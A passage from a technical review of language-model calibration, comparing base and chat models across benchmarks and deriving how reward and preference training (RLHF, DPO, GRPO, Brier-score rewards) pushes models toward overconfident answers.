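For example, suppose a calibrated model gives its preferred answer 90% of the time on each of 1,000 questions. The preferred answer is right on 900 of them. For each of those, the chance that at least one of four responses is wrong is $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%, so about 310 are kept. The preferred answer is wrong on the other 100, and practically all of those are kept. The model is then right on 310 of the remaining 410 questions, or 76%, despite its 90% confidence. The real effect is probably smaller because the four responses came from different models than the ones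 tested, although GPT-4o and the o1 models are likely to share many of GPT-4's mistakes.

The other feature works in the opposite direction. Wei and colleagues grouped the 100 answers by matching their text, not their meaning, so "October 23, 2018" and "23 October 2018" would count as different answers. This lowers the frequency of the most common answer and makes a model look less confident than it is. It may explain some of o1-preview's good result.

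*Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), a Chinese-language counterpart, repeated the stated-confidence test and included four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Calibration improved steadily with size, from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, but every model tested was overconfident whenever it stated a confidence above 50. These results extend the finding to another language and another developer's models. The comparison again included no base model.

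Anthropic's recent system cards, the documents it publishes with each new model, report on closely related behaviour. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, has a section on overconfidence. Its summary reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but made up facts slightly more often. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, reports that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

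Neither card isolates the effect of post-training. Unless otherwise stated, both report results for the final version of the model, and the summaries compare it with earlier finished models. Opus 5 may differ from Opus 4.8 because of its pretraining, its post-training or both.

Abstention rates, which developers now report more often than calibration, have a further limitation. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives SimpleQA figures for two of its small reasoning models:

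| Model | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. It was clearly better at declining to answer when it was likely to be wrong. But these figures don't measure how confident it was in the answers it gave, and a model that declines its hardest questions can still be badly overconfident on the rest.

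### Whether calibration worsens because developers do not measure it

In the September 2026 position paper *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that the lack of calibration reporting is part of the problem. They looked through the public reports for nine models: GPT-5.5, GPT-OSS, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemma 3, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3. The reports covered dozens of benchmarks, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in them. They say they may have missed isolated cases. They name the GPT-4 report as an earlier exception that later releases did not follow.

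They say calibration is lost because "training optimizes what we measure, and we (generally) do not measure calibration". Developers choose training methods that raise accuracy and don't notice any harm to calibration. They also say that developers could start reporting calibration immediately, since most benchmarks already provide the necessary confidence scores and judgments of whether each answer is right. In their view, developers still lack a shared standard that calls for reporting it.

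The part of this argument about incentives is convincing. Most benchmarks give the same zero for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing. Wei and colleagues describe an alternative that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and $-p$ for a wrong one. A model that is right with probability $q$ should then answer only if

$$q - p(1-q) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > \frac{p}{1+p}.$$

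With $p = 9$, it should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. The choice of $p$ can reverse a ranking. On plain accuracy, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini by two points. With $p = 1$, it loses by 47, scoring −51 against −4. A developer who selected models on accuracy alone would pick the one that is wrong three times as often. (Even this score is only a partial test of calibration, because it depends on whether confidence is above or below one threshold and not on whether the number is accurate.)

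The evidence that missing measurement *causes* the loss is much weaker. OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration, saw that post-training had damaged it, and released the model anyway, so measuring calibration is evidently not enough to prevent the loss. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense could reply that OpenAI didn't train for calibration, and that measuring it only helps if the results influence how developers train and select models. They may well be right, but none of these publications describes a developer that used calibration this way, so there is nothing to compare GPT-4 with.

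They also write that miscalibration "continues to grow", but the disclosures cannot support this. Showing such a trend would take before-and-after measurements on several generations of models, and they complain in the same paper that those measurements are missing. They cite the GPT-4 report for their claim that instruction tuning and RLHF both hurt calibration, even when accuracy improves. That report does not separate the two methods, and it found the base and chat models equally accurate on the exam questions.

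The reporting gap is real but narrower than the paper suggests. OpenAI published calibration curves after GPT-4, but in the SimpleQA paper instead of a release report. Anthropic included a section on overconfidence in the card for Opus 5, which was not among the nine models. Developers now almost never publish comparisons between a base model and its chat version. Outside researchers can make that comparison for Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Olmo 3, because the developers released the weights of both versions. Only the developers can make it for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

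## Base and chat versions of open-weight models compared across subjects and tasks

Many developers release the weights of both the base and chat versions of a model, so anyone can test both on the same questions. In these comparisons, the chat version has nearly always been more overconfident, whether the questions were about trivia, science, maths or logic. The size of the gap varies a lot between model families. The base versions are also badly calibrated on one kind of task, predicting facts about people that nobody could be sure of.

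### Reasoning, science and exam questions

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, 2025) tested eight pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They mainly studied merging the weights of the two versions to recover calibration, but they also report results for each version alone. They measured calibration on three benchmarks. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) has 23 tasks that need several steps of reasoning, such as logical deduction. GPQA has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question instead of four. The table gives one model from each family.

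| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, base → chat | ECE, base → chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | BBH | 54% → 63% | 0.022 → 0.325 |
| | GPQA | 35% → 34% | 0.046 → 0.597 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 42% → 40% | 0.024 → 0.533 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | BBH | 54% → 54% | 0.097 → 0.384 |
| | GPQA | 32% → 30% | 0.133 → 0.484 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 44% → 43% | 0.063 → 0.451 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BBH | 46% → 51% | 0.025 → 0.198 |
| | GPQA | 31% → 29% | 0.058 → 0.320 |
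| | MMLU-Pro | 33% → 38% | 0.059 → 0.191 |

On MMLU-Pro, ECE was higher in the chat version than in the base version for all eight pairs, with increases ranging from about threefold for Llama 3.1 8B to 27-fold for Gemma 3 4B. Accuracy mostly changed little, so the increases came from higher confidence. In the Gemma 3 family, average confidence on GPQA rose from around 40% in the base versions to over 90% in the chat versions, while accuracy stayed near a third.

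Hu and colleagues say that ECE increases by an order of magnitude, which fits the Gemma models but overstates the change for some others. For Qwen2.5 3B on GPQA, ECE less than doubled, from 0.183 to 0.347, partly because the base version was already poorly calibrated on that benchmark.

### Why accuracy limits the error

It would be natural to read the table as showing that Gemma's chat version is much worse calibrated on GPQA than on BBH. In fact, most of that difference comes from accuracy. When a model's confidence is too high in every bin, the absolute values in the ECE formula drop out, leaving

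$$\mathrm{ECE} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy} \;\le\; 1 - \text{accuracy}.$$

An overconfident model can have an ECE of at most 0.37 if it gets 63% of BBH right, and at most 0.66 if it gets 34% of GPQA right. The ECE of Gemma's chat version is about 90% of the maximum on all three benchmarks.

By the same formula, each chat model's average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its ECE, if the model is overconfident at every confidence level.

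| Chat model | BBH | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

Gemma's chat version has almost the same average confidence on a benchmark where it is right 63% of the time as on one where it is right 34% of the time. The base version's average confidence must have been within about five points of its accuracy on each, so it was lower on the harder benchmark. The chat version's pattern is far less extreme in Llama.

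The limit can also reverse a comparison between two models. On BBH, Qwen's chat version is less confident on average than Gemma's but has a higher ECE (0.384 against 0.325). Gemma gets more questions right, so its average confidence can't exceed its accuracy by as much.

Differences in accuracy don't explain the calibration gap between base and chat versions. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the two versions of each model have similar accuracy, so their calibration error could have been about equally large, but the base versions' error was very small. The limit that accuracy places on calibration error matters when comparing benchmarks, or chat models with very different accuracy.

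### Trivia and maths in the model's own words

Nakkiran and colleagues tested base and chat models on the same four datasets, using sampled-answer confidence for both. They found that base models were calibrated when they answered directly, but many of the chat models were miscalibrated, typically because they were overconfident.

On TriviaQA and SimpleQA, the chat models were overconfident overall, whether they answered in a word or phrase or in a sentence. Tan and colleagues also found overconfidence after post-training in their calibration plots for three model families on TriviaQA. On the two maths datasets, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, models that answered directly also tended to be overconfident. The only underconfident groups that Nakkiran and colleagues describe had written out their reasoning before answering.

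By this measure, a model is overconfident when it repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, such as the same wrong number in 40 of 50 attempts at a competition problem.

The filter that OpenAI used to select hard questions for SimpleQA may have exaggerated the overconfidence in OpenAI's own calibration curves. The base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested came from other developers and were well calibrated on the same questions, so the filter can't be the main reason that the chat versions of those models were overconfident.

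Accuracy limits the calibration error here too. Nakkiran and colleagues plotted each model's calibration error against its accuracy, alongside the line for a model that puts all its probability on one answer. Among the overconfident settings, they saw little relation between accuracy and error beyond the limit shown by this line. More capable chat models had smaller errors mainly because they gave fewer wrong answers to be overconfident about.

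The base and chat versions received slightly different prompts. Both got five solved examples, but the chat models got theirs inside the chat template, with explicit instructions about the format. The measured gap may therefore be partly an effect of the prompt as well as of the training. Some models, especially Qwen's, wrote out their reasoning even when told to answer in a word, so the team discarded short-style maths answers longer than 15 characters.

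### Predicting outcomes that nobody could be sure of

All the questions so far have one right answer, which a well-informed model could give with near certainty. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested models on questions that nobody could answer with certainty from the information given. They turned each record from the American Community Survey, a large survey by the US Census Bureau, into a short description of a person and asked the model to predict something about that person.

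The five tasks were to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, had a job, had public health insurance, had moved house, or had a long commute. For income, the description contained ten facts, such as age, sex and place of birth. Two people with identical descriptions can have very different incomes, so if 60% of the people who fit a description earn more than $50,000, the best possible prediction is 0.6.

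Cruz and colleagues tested 17 models with between 2 billion and 141 billion parameters. Sixteen were base and chat versions of the same eight models, and the last was GPT-4o mini, which has no public base version. The models saw no solved examples. In the main test, the question had two lettered options, and the prediction was

$$r = \frac{P(\mathrm{A})}{P(\mathrm{A}) + P(\mathrm{B})},$$

where A stands for the outcome in question. The team asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, since models tend to favour one position.

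In a second test, the prompt asked for the probability as a number between 0 and 1. The team supplied the opening "0." and completed it with the model's most likely next tokens. Stated confidence is usually a model's judgment of its own answer, but here the number is a forecast about a person.

The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) on the income task, which covers 160,000 people. ECE measures the gap between the predicted probability of a high income and how often people had one.

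| Model | Letters, base | Letters, chat | Number, base | Number, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Yi 34B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

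With lettered options, the chat version was worse calibrated than the base version in six of the eight pairs. On the employment task it was worse in five, but for Llama 3 8B it was much better, with an ECE of 0.07 against 0.34 for the base version. Excluding the two Gemma models, the average ECE on income was similar, at 0.21 for base versions and 0.23 for chat versions. This is a much weaker result than the one on quiz questions.

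Predictions were consistently more spread out in the chat versions. Base models gave nearly everyone a probability close to 0.5, while chat models often gave probabilities near 0 or 1. For Llama 3 70B, average confidence in the more likely outcome was 7 points below accuracy in the base version and 22 points above it in the chat version. Both versions had an AUROC of 0.86, so they were equally good at ranking people by income.

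The chat version of Gemma 2B, the most extreme case, predicted with near certainty that everyone had a high income. Only 37% did, so its ECE was 0.63, the highest possible at that accuracy.

Cruz and colleagues also varied how much information Mixtral 8x7B received about each person. They started with only place of birth and race and added two facts at a time. Both versions were appropriately less confident when they had fewer facts. But the standard deviation of the chat version's predictions was between 0.16 and 0.41, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for the base version, and the chat version's predictions still varied widely when the facts gave very little information about income.

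A chat model that is always nearly certain can still seem well calibrated on an easy quiz. If it gets 95% of the questions right, its ECE is about 0.05. A more capable model would have an even lower ECE without being any better at expressing doubt. On the income task, a conventional statistical model that Cruz and colleagues trained on 1.5 million people was right only 82% of the time. If that is close to the best anyone can do with these ten facts, a language model that is always nearly certain will have an ECE of at least about 0.18, however capable it is.

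Underconfidence can also go unnoticed on a quiz. A base model that assigns about 40% probability to its answers to hard questions is calibrated if it gets about 40% of them right. On the income task, the larger base models could rank people well, so their information would have justified predictions much further from 0.5.

Asking for a number improved calibration on income for eight of the nine chat models, all except Yi 34B. GPT-4o mini improved most in relative terms, with its ECE falling from 0.24 to 0.05. Most chat models also improved on the other four tasks, but results for base models were mixed. The paper concludes that post-training generally improves the calibration of numeric answers. That holds on employment, where average ECE was 0.13 for the base versions and 0.08 for the chat versions, but on income the two averages are practically the same.

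Discrimination was slightly worse on four of the five tasks when the models gave numbers. They used only a few different values, so many people got tied scores. A model with a low ECE could still discriminate poorly. On the task about moving house, the chat version of Llama 3 70B had an ECE of 0.05 when it gave numbers, but its AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing.

Overall figures can also hide errors about particular groups. When the answer options were lettered, the chat versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B gave Black people scores 0.17 and 0.13 lower on average than Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income. These were the worst cases, and some base models erred in the other direction.

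### Are base models calibrated everywhere?

The census results are the clearest evidence that base models aren't well calibrated on every task. When predicting income with lettered answer options, the base models had expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.14 to 0.25, compared with 0.03 for a simple logistic regression trained on the survey. Many base models have ECEs below 0.07 on quiz questions.

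According to the paper's abstract, base models "consistently overestimate outcome uncertainty", which is too strong. With two options, a model's confidence in the one it prefers is always at least 50%. The base versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Gemma 2B were right less than half the time on the income task, so on average they were overconfident. More accurately, base models kept their predictions too close to 0.5, and some of those predictions were on the wrong side of it.

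Part of this may come from averaging over the two orders of the options. A model that gave 0.9 to whichever option came first would average 0.5 for everyone, despite being confident on every prompt. The lack of solved examples may also have hurt, since Kadavath and colleagues found that examples improve calibration. But that alone can't explain errors this large, because the base version of Gemma 3 12B had an ECE of only 0.046 on GPQA, also without examples.

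The results don't contradict Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, which predicts calibration only on kinds of question that are reasonably common in the pretraining data. Descriptions of survey respondents followed by a two-way question about their income are probably rare. Still, a base model's confidence can't be trusted on this task, which is exactly the kind of unfamiliar task where someone would want to know whether to trust it.

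### Other languages

Translated exams test whether the gap persists across languages on the same questions. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) instruction-tuned three base models on public datasets, without preference optimization. They tested the models on GlobalMMLU, which has the MMLU questions in 42 languages, and on MMLU-ProX, a harder set with up to ten options in 29 languages. The table shows average ECE, with a range where two tuning datasets gave different results.

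| Model | GlobalMMLU, base | GlobalMMLU, tuned | MMLU-ProX, base | MMLU-ProX, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 | 0.185–0.317 | 0.040 | 0.100–0.171 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.053–0.066 | 0.150 | 0.129–0.132 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.071–0.073 | 0.143 | 0.159–0.163 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning worsened calibration in all languages. Their GlobalMMLU results match this conclusion, but on MMLU-ProX, Mistral 7B became slightly better calibrated and its accuracy rose from 24% to between 28% and 31%. Two of the three base models were also rather poorly calibrated on MMLU-ProX.

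Yoruba, a West African language, is the most interesting case because it was absent from the tuning data. After tuning, the plotted model became more confident on the Yoruba questions but no more accurate, so the accuracy it gained elsewhere did not carry over. This is close to a direct test of whether post-training harms calibration out of domain, although only the language was new and the subjects were those of an ordinary English exam.

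Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared 23 base and chat models from five families, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3. They asked the same 1,000 questions in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin and Hindi, leaving out any that depended on knowledge of a particular culture. Post-training generally worsened the calibration of option probabilities and of sampled answers, though it made both better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It improved the calibration of stated confidence.

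Calibration was best in English, and the difference between English and every other language except French was statistically significant. Models are also more accurate in English, which limits how overconfident they can be, but calibration still differed by language after Terranova and colleagues controlled for accuracy. Their ranking of languages averages over all models and readouts, so it doesn't show whether post-training harms calibration more in Hindi or Japanese than in English.

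### Subjects, and what the chat models had already seen

There is less evidence on individual subjects. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the chat versions of six models were more accurate but worse calibrated than the base versions on MMLU. Their main scores pool 57 subjects, and the MMLU-Pro scores above pool 14, so neither can show whether a chat model loses more calibration in medicine or law than in physics. GPQA comes closest to testing a single subject area. None of these comparisons has models write code.

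Splitting the existing results by subject would take little extra work, but chance would affect each subject's ECE, because MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions come to about 250 per subject. For a model like Gemma 3 12B, whose average confidence is above 90% on three very different benchmarks, ECE by subject would probably show little more than which subjects the model is bad at. Average confidence and accuracy should appear alongside ECE.

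A more basic difficulty is that post-training data may contain questions much like those in the benchmarks. For example, OpenMathInstruct-2, one of Nakkiran and colleagues' four test sets, is an instruction-tuning dataset built from two existing maths benchmarks, with about 16% of its problems derived from GSM8K. Any chat model trained on it would have seen the test questions and their worked solutions.

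*Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) describes the same problem with Super-NaturalInstructions, a large public collection of tasks. Most modern chat models have trained on all of it, so the team could not use them to test a confidence method on unseen tasks. Instead, they set aside the tasks they wanted to test and tuned T5, an older and smaller model, on 879 others.

Training on similar questions probably makes the calibration gap between base and chat models look smaller on well-known benchmarks than it would be on new tasks. If a chat model has been trained on questions like a benchmark's, it will get more of them right, so its high confidence will more often be justified. On an unfamiliar task, it may be just as confident but wrong more often, as with the Yoruba questions. The benchmark comparisons are still good evidence that post-training causes overconfidence.

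## How training on rewards and preferences raises confidence

A language model has the lowest log loss when its probabilities match how often each answer is right. A reward gives it a different target. Suppose that the model can't tell the questions in some group apart, that answer A is right on 70% of them and answer B on 30%, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If the model gives answer A with probability $s$, its average reward is

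$$0.7s + 0.3(1-s) = 0.3 + 0.4s,$$

which is highest at $s = 1$. Always answering A earns 0.70 on average, while answering A 70% of the time earns only 0.58. A model that fully maximized this reward would put 100% on answers that are right 70% of the time.

For a chatbot this is often the better behaviour. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

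### What the KL penalty does

RLHF normally stops short of this extreme because it includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For a single prompt $x$, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

To find the distribution that maximizes it, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

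where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Each response's new probability is its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes this proof of a much older result.

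The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence. But this evidence is about which responses score well, so the trained model is calibrated about the truth only if the reward carries the right information about what is true.

For two answers, the odds are easier to work with:

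$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}.$$

DPO has the same optimum. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the reward to get $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. A judge's choice between two responses depends only on the difference in their rewards, so $Z$ cancels. Substituting that difference into the reward model's training loss gives the DPO loss. A model that minimizes the DPO loss is therefore the optimum for the reward that best explains the judges' choices.

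### When a temperature can undo the change

Training's effect on calibration depends on the reward. Two examples with invented numbers illustrate this. In both, the starting model is calibrated and gives one answer a probability of 0.70 and the other 0.30.

First, let the reward equal the log of the starting model's own probability, with $\beta = 2/3$. Then $e^{r/\beta} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1.5}$, and the new probability is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{2.5}$. The probabilities of the two answers move from 0.70 and 0.30 to 0.89 and 0.11. Temperature scaling with $T = 2.5$ raises probabilities to the power $1/2.5$, so it restores the original probabilities exactly on this question and every other. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) studies this reward without a penalty, where the best policy is always to give the base model's most likely response.

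No developer uses this reward for RLHF, but rewarding correct answers can approximate it. If the starting model is calibrated, an answer it gives a 70% probability receives an average reward of 0.7. With $\beta = 0.31$, the optimum raises confidences of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90 to 0.74, 0.89 and 0.99, and a temperature of $T = 2.5$ brings them back to 0.60, 0.70 and 0.87. This could be why a single temperature worked so well on Anthropic's RLHF models in 2022.

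In the second illustration, $\beta = 0.5$ and the answer that started at a probability of 0.30 has a reward 1 higher than the other answer. Its odds rise by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$, which raises its probability to 0.76, though it is still right only 30% of the time. No temperature can restore the original probabilities, because temperature scaling never changes which answer is more probable. It can at most flatten both probabilities to 0.50. Reversing the change would require knowing the reward for each answer.

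This matters for unfamiliar domains because a reward model learns from comparisons on particular kinds of prompt, so its rewards may track correctness on some subjects and not on others. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that if sounding confident is correlated with being correct in the base model's responses, the reward model will learn that sounding confident is good. It would then reward confident mistakes on subjects where that correlation doesn't hold. Post-training could resemble the first illustration on familiar subjects and the second on unfamiliar ones, and a temperature fitted on the familiar subjects would not fix calibration on the unfamiliar ones.

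The formula also strictly applies only to prompts used in training. Most preference data consist of chat responses, not single-letter exam answers. How training changes the probabilities a model assigns to exam options therefore depends on how the network generalizes, which the derivation does not cover.

### Preference collapse

When judges disagree, preference optimization can exaggerate the majority view. In the standard model of judges' choices, if a share $p$ of them prefer response A to response B, A's reward exceeds B's by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose 60% prefer A and the starting model assigns the two equal probability. If $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 1, the optimal model gives A 60% of their combined probability. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises the odds of A over B from 1.5 to $1.5^{10} \approx 58$, which gives A 98%.

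*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this "preference collapse" and traces it to the KL penalty, which ties the trained model to the starting model's probabilities instead of the proportion of judges who preferred each response. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, use the same idea to explain overconfidence on multiple-choice questions. They argue that a model trained on preference pairs learns to put too much probability on one response in general, so it does the same with four lettered options, whether or not its choice is correct.

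The study measured the probabilities that four models assigned to the answer options on 2,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical exams) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). The table's last column estimates average confidence by adding accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE).

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 62% | 0.195 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna 7B | 43% | 0.142 | 0.58 |
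| Olmo 2 7B | 62% | 0.156 | 0.78 |
| Mistral 7B | 63% | 0.201 | 0.83 |

The models are clearly overconfident, but "collapse" is too strong a word for these averages, because a model that put nearly all its probability on one option would have an average confidence close to 1. Xiao and colleagues chose these models because they were poorly calibrated, and left out Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B chat model because its calibration was decent, so the results can't show how common the problem is.

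They also do not establish the cause. A learned preference for one chat response could plausibly carry over to a preference for one answer letter, but several other explanations would also predict overconfidence on exam questions. Temperature scaling removed between 42% and 60% of the error on questions like those used to fit it. If post-training had only sharpened calibrated probabilities, as in the first illustration, the right temperature would have removed nearly all of the error.

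### Reward models that favour confident responses

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a more direct cause of high stated confidence. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test of whether reward models score a good response above a bad one. To each response they appended a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), and they explained the scale in the prompt. They then checked which version got the higher reward, both from ordinary reward models and from models trained with DPO, whose probabilities imply a reward.

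When the two versions differed only in the confidence score, the reward models consistently gave the high-confidence version a higher reward, even if the response was the bad one of its original pair. When the good response had a low confidence score and the bad response a high one, the reward models picked the bad response much more often than without scores. By the odds formula, a fixed bonus of $b$ for high confidence multiplies the odds of stating high confidence by $e^{b/\beta}$, whether or not the answer is right.

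Leng and colleagues then tested how this bias affects training. They trained an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B on 20,480 prompts with PPO, the classic RLHF algorithm, and included a request for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. One run used an ordinary reward model, and another used the same reward model after extra training to favour high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones.

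On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the models trained with the ordinary and corrected reward models were both right 77% of the time when they answered directly, but ECE was 0.222 with the ordinary reward model and 0.121 with the corrected one. Adding accuracy and ECE gives an average stated confidence of 0.99 or 1.00 with the ordinary reward model on all six test datasets, which included maths and professional exams, and 0.87 to 0.98 with the corrected one. Since the runs used the same prompts, this is good evidence that the reward model's bias causes overconfidence.

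Ordinary RLHF, with no prompts asking for confidence, had a much smaller effect. The instruction-tuned model already had an implied confidence of 0.87 or more on every dataset when it answered directly, and PPO raised it by less than two points. Accuracy often rose by more, so ECE fell on four of the six datasets. Leng and colleagues' general claim that PPO worsens calibration does not fit these results.

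### Grading that gives nothing for "I don't know"

Benchmarks that give no credit for either a wrong answer or "I don't know" create a similar incentive. In OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes. Nine of the ten popular evaluations they examined, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, used this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10, and the grader may still score "I don't know" below a fair response that contains made-up facts.

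They propose penalizing wrong answers, as in the scoring Wei and colleagues describe, but also stating the confidence threshold in each question so that the instructions specify how cautious the model should be.

The paper's argument is based on incentives rather than a training experiment, and it explains guessing better than inflated probabilities. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. The model should have declined to answer, but its confidence, measured by how often its sampled answers agree, was appropriately low. For training to make the model overconfident by this measure, it must also make the model give the same guess every time.

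### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Training on maths and code often uses this kind of grading as the reward. GRPO, the usual algorithm, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If seven out of ten responses are right, each right one gets a score of $+0.65$ and each wrong one $-1.53$. Training then makes the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), the reward "carries no signal about how confident the model should be". If all ten responses are wrong, every score is zero, so a model that makes the same mistake every time isn't corrected.

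In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B this way on maths problems. The model's average confidence on AIME24, a set of 30 hard competition problems, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Overconfidence, measured as ECE restricted to the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The test is small, but confidence rose steadily during training.

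They also offer a proof that, without a term that rewards variety, every optimal policy puts all its probability on a single response. This is not true when a question has several correct responses, because any mixture of them earns the full reward. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps them in their original proportions, since each one's probability rises by the same factor. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a better reason to expect collapse. A real network may be unable to represent that mixture, but it can easily learn to produce one correct response token by token. When the KL coefficient $\beta$ is small, training tends towards such a policy.

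If a model gets every training question right, certainty does no harm on those questions, but it can on new ones. Ma and colleagues point out that a network's outputs change smoothly with its input, while the correct answer can change abruptly. A model that is nearly certain of its answer to one problem will therefore be nearly certain of the same answer to a similar problem, even when the correct answer is different.

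### Adding a calibration term to the reward

If the reward causes the problem, a different reward might fix it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ with its answer and subtract the Brier score from the reward:

$$R = z - (q - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out as

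$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any answer, the best confidence to state is $q = p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. In the example with answers A and B, the expected reward is 0.49 for giving A with 70% confidence, 0.40 for A with 100% confidence, and 0.09 for B with 30% confidence.

The correctness term is essential. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. The choice of scoring rule matters too. Damani and colleagues show that log loss, which has no upper limit, doesn't work here. With log loss in place of the Brier term, an honest answer earns

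$$p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p),$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is below about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero, so the model would do better to give one whenever its best answer was less than 65% likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B with both rewards, using GRPO without a KL penalty. One set of runs used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack the information it needed. Other runs used maths problems. The table shows stated confidence on the same kinds of question as in training.

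| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

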